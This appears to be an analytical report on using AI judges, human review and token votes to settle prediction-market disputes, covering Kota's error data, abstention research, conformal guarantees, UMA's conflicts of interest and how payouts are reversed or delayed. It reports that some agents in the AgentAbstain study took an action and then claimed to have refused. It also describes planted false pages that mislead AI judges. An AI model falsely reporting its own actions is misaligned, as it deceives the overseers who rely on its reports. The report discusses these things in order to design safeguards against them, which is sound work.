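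Both approaches depend on good estimates of p. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule does poorly when the probabilities are significantly wrong, and proposed different thresholds for different answers. Separate thresholds would suit settlement, because the models wrongly answered No in all four of Kota's examples of shared mistakes. A designer might therefore require more confidence for a No than for a Yes.

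### Disagreement and confidence

Kota tested two signals that a system can observe before it pays out: whether the three models agreed, and their average stated confidence. Unanimous answers were right 88.34% of the time, compared with only 57.82% for split votes. Kota then divided the questions at the median confidence, 0.91. The last two columns below are calculated from Kota's figures, and the final one assumes h = 0.99 and C = $200, as before.

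| Group | Questions | Right | Wrong answers | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% | 12 | $18,000 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% | 102 | $850 |
| Split vote | 211 | 57.82% | 89 | $490 |

The 99% accuracy figure for people is too high for the last two groups, because questions that are hard for models are often hard for people. But even if people got only 80% of the split cases right, review would be worthwhile for losses above about $900.

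Escalating only split votes would miss more than half of the errors, since 114 of the 203 came with a unanimous vote. If the system also escalates unanimous answers with lower confidence, only about 12 errors remain among 563 automatic settlements. But people then have to review the other 626 questions, or 52.6% of the total, and the system was already right on about 70% of those. Confidence helped only when the models agreed, since split votes were right about as often when confidence was high (56.5%) as when it was low (58.2%).

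Kota also ranked all the questions by average confidence, adding 1 to the score for unanimity. At 50% coverage (the share of cases the system decides without a person), 97.47% of the automatic answers were right. At 75% coverage, 90.12% were right, but that figure is an average over all the automatic answers. Among those added by raising coverage from 50% to 75%, only about 75% were right. Because the escalation rule applies to each case, a designer should look at accuracy close to the cut-off.

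The $18,000 figure is also uncertain, mainly because it rests on only 12 errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 1.2% to 3.7%, which gives a break-even loss between $7,400 and $100,000. The real range is wider because many of the questions came from the same markets. Kota also set the confidence cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same questions, but the bias from this is probably small because the cut-off was the median, which wasn't chosen to produce the best result.

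The accuracy of unanimous answers also depends on the subject. They were right 88% of the time overall, but at most 73% of the time on company questions. An exchange that relied on the overall figure would send too few company markets to a person. It would also send too few markets that are under attack, where a convincing false page can make all the judges confident.

A system needs fewer human reviews when its confidence is a better guide to whether it is right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

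For an exchange with 10,000 settlements, that is a difference of 960 reviews. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that what people can catch depends on their workload and the evidence available to them.

### Letting an agent decline to answer

Because Kota's models couldn't abstain, a No could mean either that the event hadn't happened or that the packet contained nothing useful. In the S&P 500 case, a No based on old forecasts counted the same as one based on the index's actual values.

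Kota proposes adding abstention as a third answer and notes that the voting rule would also have to change. For example, if two agents abstain and one answers Yes, the system should escalate the case to a person instead of treating the single vote as a decision. Some of the 114 unanimous errors would then have been a mix of votes and abstentions, which a program can detect.

A correct No often rests on a lack of evidence, so an agent that abstained whenever it lacked explicit proof would send many of these cases to people. A more useful test is whether the packet contains a source that would have reported the event if it had happened. A complete list of a season's *Saturday Night Live* hosts, published after the season ended, would justify a No on Glen Powell, but a list of the hosts confirmed so far would not.

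Current evidence suggests that agents often fail to abstain when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of office-style tasks in simulated software. The tasks in each pair differed by a single change, which determined whether the agent should act or should instead refuse or ask for clarification. An agent scored only if it got both tasks right, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero.

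The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category. The models averaged 28% on it, barely above the 25% an agent could reach by acting at random. In one such task, which resembles the payroll case, a file's metadata listed its version as 2024, while the official registry listed it as 2025.

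Some of the warning signs appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent saw the sign in a tool's output and carried on. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took the action and then claimed to have refused. A settlement system can prevent this last failure by having a separate program, rather than the judge, release the money, and only after that program receives a valid Yes or No.

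Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in newer models, though newer models may still do better. Later Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than earlier ones, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at abstaining. The tasks were written by AI and didn't involve settlement, so the exact rates may not apply to settling markets.

The agent's output also needs a separate option for abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, counts phrases such as "I am not sure" as abstaining. That makes sense for a chatbot whose user reads the reply, but a payout program reads only the field marked Yes or No, so it would miss any doubts in the explanation.

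### Methods that promise an error rate

A designer can calculate a confidence cut-off that comes with a statistical guarantee instead of choosing one by eye. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for models that judge which of two texts people would prefer.

1. The designer chooses the highest acceptable error rate, α, and a small chance, δ, that the guarantee fails.
2. The model judges a set of calibration cases that people have already labelled, and gives its confidence in each.
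3. A program starts with a very strict cut-off, counts the errors among the cases above it, and works out the highest error rate that is still plausible given that count.
4. The program lowers the cut-off step by step for as long as this highest plausible rate stays at or below α.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting cut-off satisfies

P(the model agrees with people | its confidence is above the cut-off) ≥ 1 − α

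Many cases are needed to establish a low error rate. With δ at 10%, it takes 114 cases without an error to guarantee an error rate of at most 2%, and 230 to guarantee at most 1%. Kota's 12 errors in 563 cases would support a guarantee of at most about 3.1%, and only if Kota had fixed the cut-off beforehand.

Jung and colleagues used 500 calibration cases and tried cheaper models first, passing a case to a stronger model when the cheaper one wasn't confident enough. On a set of text summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the system decided 55.7% of the cases. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the chosen δ of 10%. Accepting GPT-4's judgment whenever its confidence reached 90% decided 89.6% of the cases but met the target in only 42% of the splits. These are old models, but the calculation works with any model. The guarantee is for agreement with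 the people who labelled the cases, which in settlement would usually mean agreement with past rulings, including the wrong ones.

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method, conformal prediction, to debates among three models. Each model gives a probability for every possible answer, and the system averages them. It keeps all the answers above a calibrated threshold, acts if only one remains, and sends the case to a person if there are several. The method guarantees that the answers kept will include the right one in, for example, 95% of cases.

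On 4,158 exam questions, the debates ended in a unanimous wrong answer 586 times and a unanimous right answer 3,434 times. The method flagged 81.9% of the wrong answers, but also 31.9% of the right ones. If the system had acted on the rest, about 4% of those answers would have been wrong, compared with 15% of all the unanimous answers. But reviewers would have received about 1,100 right answers along with 480 wrong ones. A much simpler rule, which escalated a case whenever the average probability of the top answer was below 95%, did nearly as well, flagging 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones.

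The guarantee holds on average over all questions, but results differed by subject. In law the method flagged almost everything, including 95.9% of the correct unanimous answers. In mathematics it caught only 11.4% of the wrong unanimous answers. It would also help reviewers less in settlement than in a ten-option exam, where it can narrow the choice to two or three. When it keeps both answers to a Yes/No question, the reviewer learns only that the system couldn't rule out either answer.

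All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own method and of conformal prediction generally. Small differences may not matter much. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on the outputs of one group of chatbots and tested on another, the guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. But prediction-market exchanges introduce new kinds of contract, and a cut-off calibrated on football gives little assurance for a disputed election.

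An attacker can create cases unlike those used for calibration. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, report that a 90% guarantee fell to 74% when an adversary did this. An exchange should therefore also send people a random sample of its automatic settlements, including confident and unanimous ones, or it may not notice that the error rate has risen. The sample has to be fairly large, because at Kota's rate 100 such cases would contain only about two errors.

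### Reviewers who agree too easily

The escalation rule treats the reviewer's accuracy, h, as fixed, but accuracy also depends on how the reviewer uses the system's answer. Suppose a reviewer is right 99% of the time after a proper check but accepts the system's answer without checking in a share d of cases. The reviewer's advantage over the system then shrinks from h − p to (1 − d)(h − p). If the reviewer skips the check in half the cases, the break-even loss in the first example doubles to about $36,000.

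People relied too heavily on automation long before language models existed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, who found that flight crews followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

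*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested one possible remedy, showing the reviewer the AI's reasoning, with 752 people who acted as hiring managers. For each applicant, they made their own decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned money for every correct decision. In the first 20 rounds, they saw the same ratings for education and experience as the AI. In the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it.

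| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, extra rating | Accuracy gained with the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with the AI more often, even when they knew it lacked an important fact. Making the reasoning longer had little further effect. When settling a market, a reviewer who remembers that the first payroll figure was 112,000 might disregard it after reading a fluent argument based on 87,000.

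The last column probably overstates the harm. Chen and colleagues report that the reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds, when the AI was the better judge, so those groups started out more accurate and had less to gain from the extra rating. The increase in agreement is clearer evidence than the loss of accuracy. The task was also artificial, because a formula determined who should be hired, and an experienced reviewer might respond differently.

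Other research also suggests that explanations persuade people more reliably than they inform them. Kota cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, and improved accuracy no more than showing the AI's confidence did. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. A direct link to the original payroll release makes the 87,000 figure easy to check, while a long explanation of why it is below 100,000 does not.

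*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly found that people who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. The correlations were modest, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to open the evidence.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. Everyone in Chen and colleagues' experiment decided first, and the AI's reasoning still drew them towards its answer.

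There is less direct evidence on workload. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends managing it so that reviewers have time to deliberate, but frequent escalation can make that difficult. Suppose an exchange settles 1,000 markets a day and escalates 52.6% of them, the rate in Kota's study. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take about 175 hours, or 22 people working eight-hour days. If only ten people are available, they have about nine minutes per case.

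Sending reviewers more cases can also change what they expect to find. In Kota's escalated group, about 30% of the system's answers were wrong, so a reviewer would be reminded regularly to check. If people also had to approve the confident unanimous answers, only about one in 47 of those would be wrong, and reviewers might start to assume that the system is right. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most experiments on human oversight use artificial tasks. Nobody seems to have measured these effects among people who settle markets for a living.

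### What a reviewer should receive

In the payroll case, a reviewer who received only the evidence packet and the judges' unanimous No would probably approve that verdict. To catch the mistake, the reviewer needs the full settlement rules and the government's original release, with its publication date.

The reviewer should also see what is in doubt. If one judge flags the figure as a possible revision, the system can show the question "Is 87,000 the first published figure?" with the relevant line from each source. This directs the reviewer to the problem without arguing for an answer. When the judges agree but have low confidence, the system should list what evidence is missing, such as a source from the day of the release.

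The system's answer and reasoning can stay hidden until the reviewer has recorded a decision. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for AI-assisted social science, with human review before the results are visible and fixed calculations left to ordinary code, though it didn't measure how the reviewers behaved. If the reviewer's answer differs from the system's, a second person could look at the case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends asking reviewers for a written reason when they agree with the system as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping.

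An exchange can time careful reviews of past cases to learn how long reviewers need, then set its cut-off so that the available staff can handle the escalated cases. If too many cases arrive, by chance or because an attacker has planted pages to provoke disagreement, letting them wait is safer than shortening each review. The largest markets should go first because mistakes in them cost the most.

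Sending a case to a person helps only if that person can stop the payment, not just comment on it before it goes through. The payout program should hold the money until the reviewer decides, even if the deadline passes. The reviewer must also have nothing to gain from either answer, which isn't always true of the people who decide disputed markets today.

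## How people decide disputed cases and where their judgment can be bought

UMA's token holders have the final say in Polymarket disputes that reach them, and they can vote on markets they have bet on. In spring 2026, Garrick Wilhelm, a new trader in British Columbia, bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and traders disagreed about whether it covered Hezbollah. According to The Wall Street Journal, voters holding 87% of the tokens in the vote decided that it did, and Wilhelm, who thought the ruling was wrong, lost his bet.

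An automated system would send its hardest cases to people like these. Their mistakes matter more than an agent's because usually no later step can correct them.

### What the fine for minority voters rewards

UMA weights votes by tokens and fines those who vote with the minority, which it says pushes voters towards the correct outcome. The fines work well when the answer is obvious, such as who won a football match. Voters know the result and expect the others to know it too, so voting for the true answer is the safest way to avoid a fine.

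On a doubtful question, the safest vote and the honest vote can differ. Suppose a voter is 80% sure that the rules require No, but thinks there is a 70% chance that most tokens will go to Yes. If the fine for voting with the minority is s, the expected fine is 0.7s for voting No and 0.3s for voting Yes. The voter's opinion of the rules affects these figures only as a clue to how others will vote, and the intentions of large holders may be a better clue. Some traders watch UMA.rocks, a startup that lets holders pool tokens and delegate their votes to a committee. It accounted for 8% of the votes in recent disputes.

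A voter with money in the market has a further incentive. If the voter's contracts would pay $50,000 on a Yes, and the vote raises the chance of Yes by ten percentage points, voting Yes is worth $5,000 on average. The fine deters a dishonest Yes vote only if the voter's expected loss from it is more than $5,000. When manipulation succeeds, the manipulators are in the majority, so the honest voters pay the fine.

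Someone without tokens can buy them for the vote and sell them afterwards, so the votes cost only the loss on resale. If $5 million of tokens fell by 4% in the meantime, the votes would have cost $200,000.

Long-term holders of UMA tokens have a reason to protect UMA's reputation. Someone with $10 million in tokens would lose $500,000 if a scandalous ruling cut the token's price by 5%. But the risk of that loss restrains holders only if token buyers would notice a bad ruling and care about it, and few people would notice one in a small market.

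### Who casts the votes

The Journal compared blockchain records with Polymarket accounts over the year before its May 2026 article. It linked at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

We can conclude from these figures that conflicts of interest are common, but not that they change many results. A voter with a Polymarket account may have no position in the disputed market, and an interested voter may hold very few tokens. The Journal may also have undercounted conflicts, since a trader could hide a stake by betting from a separate wallet. Better measures would be how often interested voters backed their own side and how many rulings would have changed without their votes.

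Wallets are also an imperfect measure of concentration. A pool's wallet can represent many people, while one person can own several wallets.

James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the Cayman Islands foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He attributed the complaints to a small number of traders looking for someone to blame for their losses. Polymarket's spokeswoman pointed to the 0.2% of contracts that reach a vote and said that UMA avoids giving all the authority to a single decision-maker. (Polymarket has a data partnership with Dow Jones, the Journal's publisher.)

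The 0.2% figure is reassuring about the typical contract, but it gives a tiny market the same weight as a huge one. Gensyn, which is developing a competing system, estimates that UMA votes settled Polymarket contracts worth roughly $1 billion in April 2026. The percentage also depends on which markets Polymarket includes in the total. A five-minute bitcoin contract produces 288 markets a day, and Chainlink's data settles them without a vote. If Polymarket counts them, adding more of these markets would lower the percentage without making UMA's votes safer.

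By May, more than 1,150 Polymarket bets had led to disputes in 2026, already more than in all of 2025, according to figures the Journal took from Betmoar, a trading terminal. Trading also grew, so this doesn't show that the average market became more likely to end in a dispute.

In April, UMA.rocks dismissed a committee member known as Scout over allegations of past market manipulation, which he denied. Scout acknowledged that he routinely bet on disputed contracts while voting on them. He defended the conflict of interest by arguing that voters with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on a dispute, while traders have a reason to research it properly.

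He is probably right that traders do more research, but someone who holds Yes contracts has a reason to look for evidence of Yes, which makes them a dangerous judge even if they are a useful advocate. Traders can already submit evidence in UMA's debate on Discord, so they could contribute their research without voting. But excluding them from the vote would be difficult because most voters are anonymous.

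### Three disputes with different causes

A Polymarket contract asked whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. According to Gensyn, one holder with more than 25% of UMA's tokens forced a Yes without any evidence of a deal, and $7 million in bets settled on that result.

A quarter of the tokens is not a majority, so the holder could have forced the result only with low turnout or support from other voters. If all tokens had been used to vote, the holder would have needed about a third of the other votes. If only half had been used, the holder's quarter would have equalled everyone else's votes combined. The fine may also have helped, since voters who expected the large holder to win had a reason to vote the same way. Gensyn identifies the concentration of votes as the main problem. Clearer wording would have made little difference, because whether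 two governments have signed a deal is normally a matter of record.

Traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would appear in public in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He wore a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. The BBC and the New York Post called the outfit a suit, according to a16z crypto, but some traders objected that he had no tie and that the pieces didn't match. Traders proposed and disputed both answers, and UMA's voters chose No. They cited an earlier ruling that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to Gensyn.

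a16z crypto treats this as a case of conflicts of interest, and UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected claims of manipulation. The ruling can't settle that disagreement, because an honest voter could have defended either answer. Ambiguous wording also makes it easier to hide a dishonest vote. But even a panel with no money at stake would have had to decide what "suit" meant, so the contract mainly needed a definition, perhaps with photographs of outfits that would and wouldn't count.

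The same kind of problem has arisen with more money involved. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement satisfied a contract that required a "permanent" peace deal.

In the third dispute, two exchanges reached different answers about the same appearance. Traders had bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl. She appeared briefly during Bad Bunny's halftime show, dancing and mouthing the lyrics, but had no microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket counted her presence on stage as a performance and paid Yes holders. Kalshi's rules did not count dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument. Kalshi found it unclear whether she had sung, froze trading and settled at the last traded price, which gave Yes holders 26 cents per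 contract and No holders 74 cents.

Even if both exchanges applied their own rules correctly, traders who thought the two contracts were interchangeable could lose money. Someone who had bought Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket, expecting the pair to pay $1 whatever happened, would have received 26 cents. An AI judge that could only answer Yes or No could not have matched Kalshi's ruling, so a test that used the ruling as its answer key would have to exclude this market or allow a third outcome.

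Settling at the last price is a compromise between the two sides, but it gives anyone who expects it a reason to push the price just before trading stops, as traders apparently did with bitcoin. An average over a longer period would be harder to push. The price also partly reflects traders' guesses about the ruling, a problem that a16z crypto describes in disputed markets generally. By settling at that price, Kalshi based its decision partly on guesses about what it would decide.

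### The trust Kalshi requires

Kalshi, like most prediction-market companies, resolves disputes itself, and its senior staff handle the harder cases. Where the rules don't resolve an ambiguity, Kalshi has sole discretion over how to settle the market.

An exchange can forbid its judges to trade and dismiss those who do, which is much harder with anonymous token holders. It also has little direct reason to prefer Yes or No, because traders bet against one another, not the exchange. But it may want to please its largest customers or avoid bad publicity, and splitting the money between the two sides can be a convenient way to do that. Traders can see how many tokens backed each answer in a UMA vote, but at Kalshi they have to trust that the staff considered the evidence fairly.

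Outside checks on Kalshi are limited. One trader who held Yes contracts in the Cardi B market complained to the CFTC and sought about $3,700. In response to the dispute, the agency stressed that exchanges operate under their own rulebooks, which it doesn't write.

Steptoe advises exchanges to define key terms, specify in advance what evidence they will use, test the rules against unusual cases and limit their own discretion. These steps would help traders as well as the exchange. The firm also recommends that exchanges require individual arbitration and bar class actions, which would mainly protect the exchange. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover a few hundred dollars, so for traders with small losses, joining others may be the only realistic way to challenge a ruling.

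### Polymarket's part in its disputes

Polymarket's staff decided disputes in its early years. The company began sending them to UMA in early 2022, when it settled with the CFTC. The Journal reports that relying on dispersed token holders supported Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform beyond US regulation. In its terms of use, Polymarket disclaims responsibility for disputes over how markets resolve. But it still writes the rules and publishes clarifications, and on rare occasions it has overruled UMA.

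A lawsuit now challenges this division of responsibility. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that William Wood and Thomas Bush filed a complaint in the New York Supreme Court on 3 July 2026. Both held Yes contracts in a market on whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy disclosed in an official filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May, but UMA's voters settled the market as No on 3 June.

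The dispute arose because Strategy filed its disclosure of the sale on 1 June, a day after the deadline, as Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports. Some token holders defended No on that ground. Wood and Bush allege that Polymarket added a clarification that effectively required public confirmation by 31 May, although the original rules required only a sale by that date. They argue that the market was about the sale, and that the filing was only evidence of it.

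A deadline for evidence can be reasonable, because a market can't stay open forever in case a document turns up, but the deadline has to be in the rules before people trade. The filing was already public when the vote ended, so waiting for it would not have delayed the result further. If the complaint describes the original rules accurately, Yes seems the better answer. An AI judge could have given either answer depending on whether its evidence packet included the clarification, so the packet should record the date of every rule change.

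The complaint also alleges that Polymarket controlled the result despite pointing to UMA. According to ReadWrite's *Polymarket lawsuit challenges Bitcoin market resolution rules*, the complaint cites Polymarket's role in drafting the rules, posting the clarification, keeping trading open afterwards and accepting the final outcome. The claims include breach of contract and deceptive practices. Wood and Bush want the $1 per contract that a Yes would have paid, along with other damages. Polymarket had not responded publicly when The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* appeared. No ruling on these allegations had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

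Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the dispute process "messy" in March 2026 and promised improvements without giving details. In October, Polymarket announced a new version of its software with a component that can take answers from UMA, Chainlink and other sources, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). Polymarket tentatively planned to use it for new markets from 2 November. The component could make it easier to send some questions to a different oracle. But UMA remains an option, and the announced changes don't address its token-weighted voting or its voters' conflicts of interest.

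### How often models agree with UMA

An AI judge might be a useful comparison if token holders have conflicts of interest. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (April 2026) collected 558 disputed Polymarket events and tested five models on the 259 that had a final result. Each model could search the web and judged every case three times, with the majority answer counting as its verdict.

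| Model | Agreed with the final result | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The top three models are only four cases apart, so their order means little. Consistency is a poor guide to agreement with UMA. The search version of GPT-4o repeated its answers more often than the ordinary version but agreed with UMA less often.

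These percentages measure agreement with UMA, not accuracy. Suppose the questions all have Yes/No answers and UMA got 5% of them wrong. DeepSeek could have been right anywhere from about 85% of the time, if it repeated all of UMA's mistakes, to about 95%, if it avoided them all. Independent readers could judge the 27 cases where DeepSeek and UMA disagreed, without knowing either answer, which would give some idea of which was right.

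The test may also have been easier than deciding UMA's votes. In a typical record, one dispute is followed by a second proposal and then settlement. Under Polymarket's procedure, a question goes to a vote only after a second dispute, so some of the 259 cases may never have reached a vote. The researchers also relied on an instruction to keep the models from using information published after the decision. A model that didn't follow it could have found the result online.

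Wen and colleagues then asked four models to predict disputes from a contract's wording and dates. They used 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was most accurate at 57.0%, followed by DeepSeek at 54.1%, Qwen at 47.3% and GPT-4o at 40.0%.

Claude's warnings would be of little use on a live exchange because disputes are rare. It flagged 34% of the disputed events and 20% of the undisputed ones. The full data has 558 disputes among 140,582 events, and at that rate fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings would precede a dispute.

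The researchers conclude that wording gives too little information and that disputes arise mainly from events after trading begins. The second claim is plausible, since sport accounted for 31.5% of the disputed events, more than any other category, and UMA says that most disputes concern proposals made too early. Even a clear contract can attract a proposal before the match is over. But the wording seems to contain some information, because reversing GPT-4o's answers would have been right 60% of the time. GPT-4o may have looked for vague wording when many disputes were about timing.

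### A larger majority to overturn an AI

Under Gensyn's design, token holders would need 95% of the votes to overturn an AI that errs 5% of the time. The table shows what happens under this threshold when one attacker always wants the wrong answer to a Yes/No question and everyone else votes correctly.

| Attacker's share of the votes | Wrong results if a simple majority can overturn the AI | Wrong results if overturning takes 95% |
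|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 8% | 0% | 5% |
| 25% | 0% | 5% |
| 60% | 100% | 5% |

The higher threshold greatly limits an attacker with 60% of the votes, who could otherwise decide every case. But it lets attackers with 8% or 25%, who could never win under a simple majority, stop every mistake the AI makes from being overturned. Gensyn's claim that large holders would need more tokens is therefore true only when the AI is right.

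The Journal's figures suggest that in most disputes at least one wallet could block a correction alone, because if ten wallets hold more than half of the votes, the largest must hold more than 5%. UMA.rocks, with 8%, could also do so. The proposal would help against ten wallets that conspire, but could make UMA less safe if the main danger is one trader acting alone.

If the AI's error rate in disputes were about 10%, roughly the rate at which the best model disagreed with UMA, the formula would lower the threshold to 90%. An attacker would then need slightly more than 10% of the votes to block a correction, but the AI would make twice as many mistakes that an attacker could keep from being corrected.

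Even without an attacker, honest people seldom reach 95% agreement on an ambiguous rule. The 87% majority in the Hezbollah contract vote couldn't have overturned an AI that had first given the opposite answer. In cases like this, the AI would effectively make the final decision. A trader who could mislead it with a planted page would need only a small block of votes to keep the wrong answer in place.

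Gensyn suggests setting the threshold according to the AI's confidence in each answer. If the model estimated a 40% chance of error, overturning its answer would take 60% of the votes. If it estimated 2%, overturning the answer would take 98%. This would work for disputes like the one about the suit, provided the model reported low confidence. But it would also make confident mistakes the hardest to overturn, and those are the kind that a convincing false report produces.

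Gensyn also suggests starting with a cheap model and letting anyone pay to have a more expensive one reconsider the case, with a token vote only as a last resort. That would correct some simple errors before they reached the voters, though models often make the same mistakes. If there was a vote, an exchange could give the AI's answer less protection. When most votes went against the AI but fell short of the higher threshold, the exchange could hold the money and send the case to a panel of people with no position in the market.

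## Limiting the damage of a wrong decision

Some wrong answers will get past every check, including the reviewer's. The damage depends on how much money is paid out, how quickly the recipients withdraw it, who else acts on the answer, and whether anyone can reverse the payment.

In the payroll case, $50,000 goes to the wrong side. Suppose the exchange holds this money in customer accounts and the recipients withdraw a tenth of what remains each hour. After six hours, 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% is still there, so the exchange could take back about $26,600. After a day, it could take back only about $4,000. On a blockchain, it may recover nothing even after a minute, because the money is in wallets that only their owners control.

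### Reversal and compensation

Gensyn says smart contracts, the programs that pay out on a blockchain, act irreversibly on an oracle's answer, but people can sometimes undo the result. In 2019, the trading protocol Synthetix received a wrong exchange rate for the Korean won, and traders exploited it. Gensyn reports that those trades were reversed.

An exchange can also let the payments stand and compensate the people who lost. After an attack on its international platform on 29 October 2026, Polymarket set up a $3.9 million programme to cover funds stolen from wallets and losses from a pause in trading. By the next afternoon, 95% of the affected wallets had received full refunds, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Says 95% of Attack-Hit Wallets Were Fully Refunded*. The programme did not compensate for wrong settlements.

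Kalshi has compensated traders for wrong settlements. In early January 2026, it incorrectly settled several markets on NFL teams' win totals, according to nexteventhorizon's *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?*. One trader had bet that the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10.5 games. They won 12, but the trader got no winnings. Kalshi first refunded only the price traders had paid for their contracts, and a moderator called this the final result. After the newsletter's author publicized the case, Kalshi paid the full $1 per contract. A trader who had paid 60 cents would have received 60 cents at first and another 40 later.

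Kalshi presumably let the traders on the wrong side keep their money, and so paid out on both sides. That is the fairest remedy for traders, but an exchange can afford it only when the error is small. As nexteventhorizon acknowledges, it would be much harder with tens of millions of dollars at stake.

Kalshi's email to the traders mentioned a review but no rule that entitled them to the money. Under the January 2025 version of Kalshi's rulebook, the Outcome Review Committee could examine a market before settlement and had 24 hours to make a final decision. Kalshi accepted liability for losses only if an arbitrator found gross negligence, recklessness or fraud. The rulebook provided for arbitration, although DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* claims that there is no formal arbitration. Filing a claim for less than $5,000 cost $500. The arbitrator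 could order the fee repaid, but few people would risk $500 to recover a $300 loss.

The rules on mistaken trades are more specific. In July 2025, Kalshi repriced some of the $162,000 in baseball trades that had gone through in 12 seconds, apparently because of a technical error in a large trader's systems. O'Boyle (2025) found that some of the new prices still looked far from fair. A month later, Kalshi proposed a $10,000 fee for reviewing a trade (O'Boyle, 2025, *Kalshi Tweaks 'Trader Error' Rules As Prediction Markets Eye Institutional Traders*). The rule that Kalshi (2025) filed gave traders 15 minutes to request a review. These rules cover the price of a trade, not the outcome of a market, but a short deadline makes sense for both because other people start relying on the result immediately.

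The CFTC, a US regulator, made a similar argument in July 2026, after a Michigan court told Kalshi to void and refund certain trades by people in the state. Kalshi planned to sell their positions at the market price and cover any shortfall itself. In its *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026), the CFTC blocked the plan and directed Kalshi to honour the trades. It argued that covering the direct losses doesn't remove all the harm, because traders budget around the results they expect and may hold related contracts whose prices would swing. LexBlog's *CFTC Stays Kalshi Emergency Rule, Directs Exchange to Honor Trades* (2026) adds that an exchange-traded contract, unlike a casino bet, has no single counterparty against whom to reverse it.

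The Michigan trades were valid, so the order doesn't decide what should happen after a wrong settlement. But its reasoning favours paying the rightful winners over taking money back from people who have already relied on it.

### Delays, limits and stops

Delaying payment gives people time to find a mistake before the money is paid out. Suppose $1 million is due, the answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, and people find half of any remaining errors every 12 hours. Without a delay, the expected wrong payment is $20,000. The first 12 hours of waiting save $10,000, the next 12 save $5,000, and the saving keeps halving after that. At 5% interest a year, each 12 hours costs the winners about $68, so waiting is worthwhile for about four days. If traders could earn 0.5% a day with the money instead, each 12 hours would cost $2,500, and the best delay would be about a day.

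Doubling the payment doubles both the savings and the interest, so this calculation gives no reason to hold larger sums for longer. Two other reasons to do so are that large markets attract more attackers, which raises the chance of error, and that a $5 million mistake may put an exchange out of business even if it can absorb a $5,000 one.

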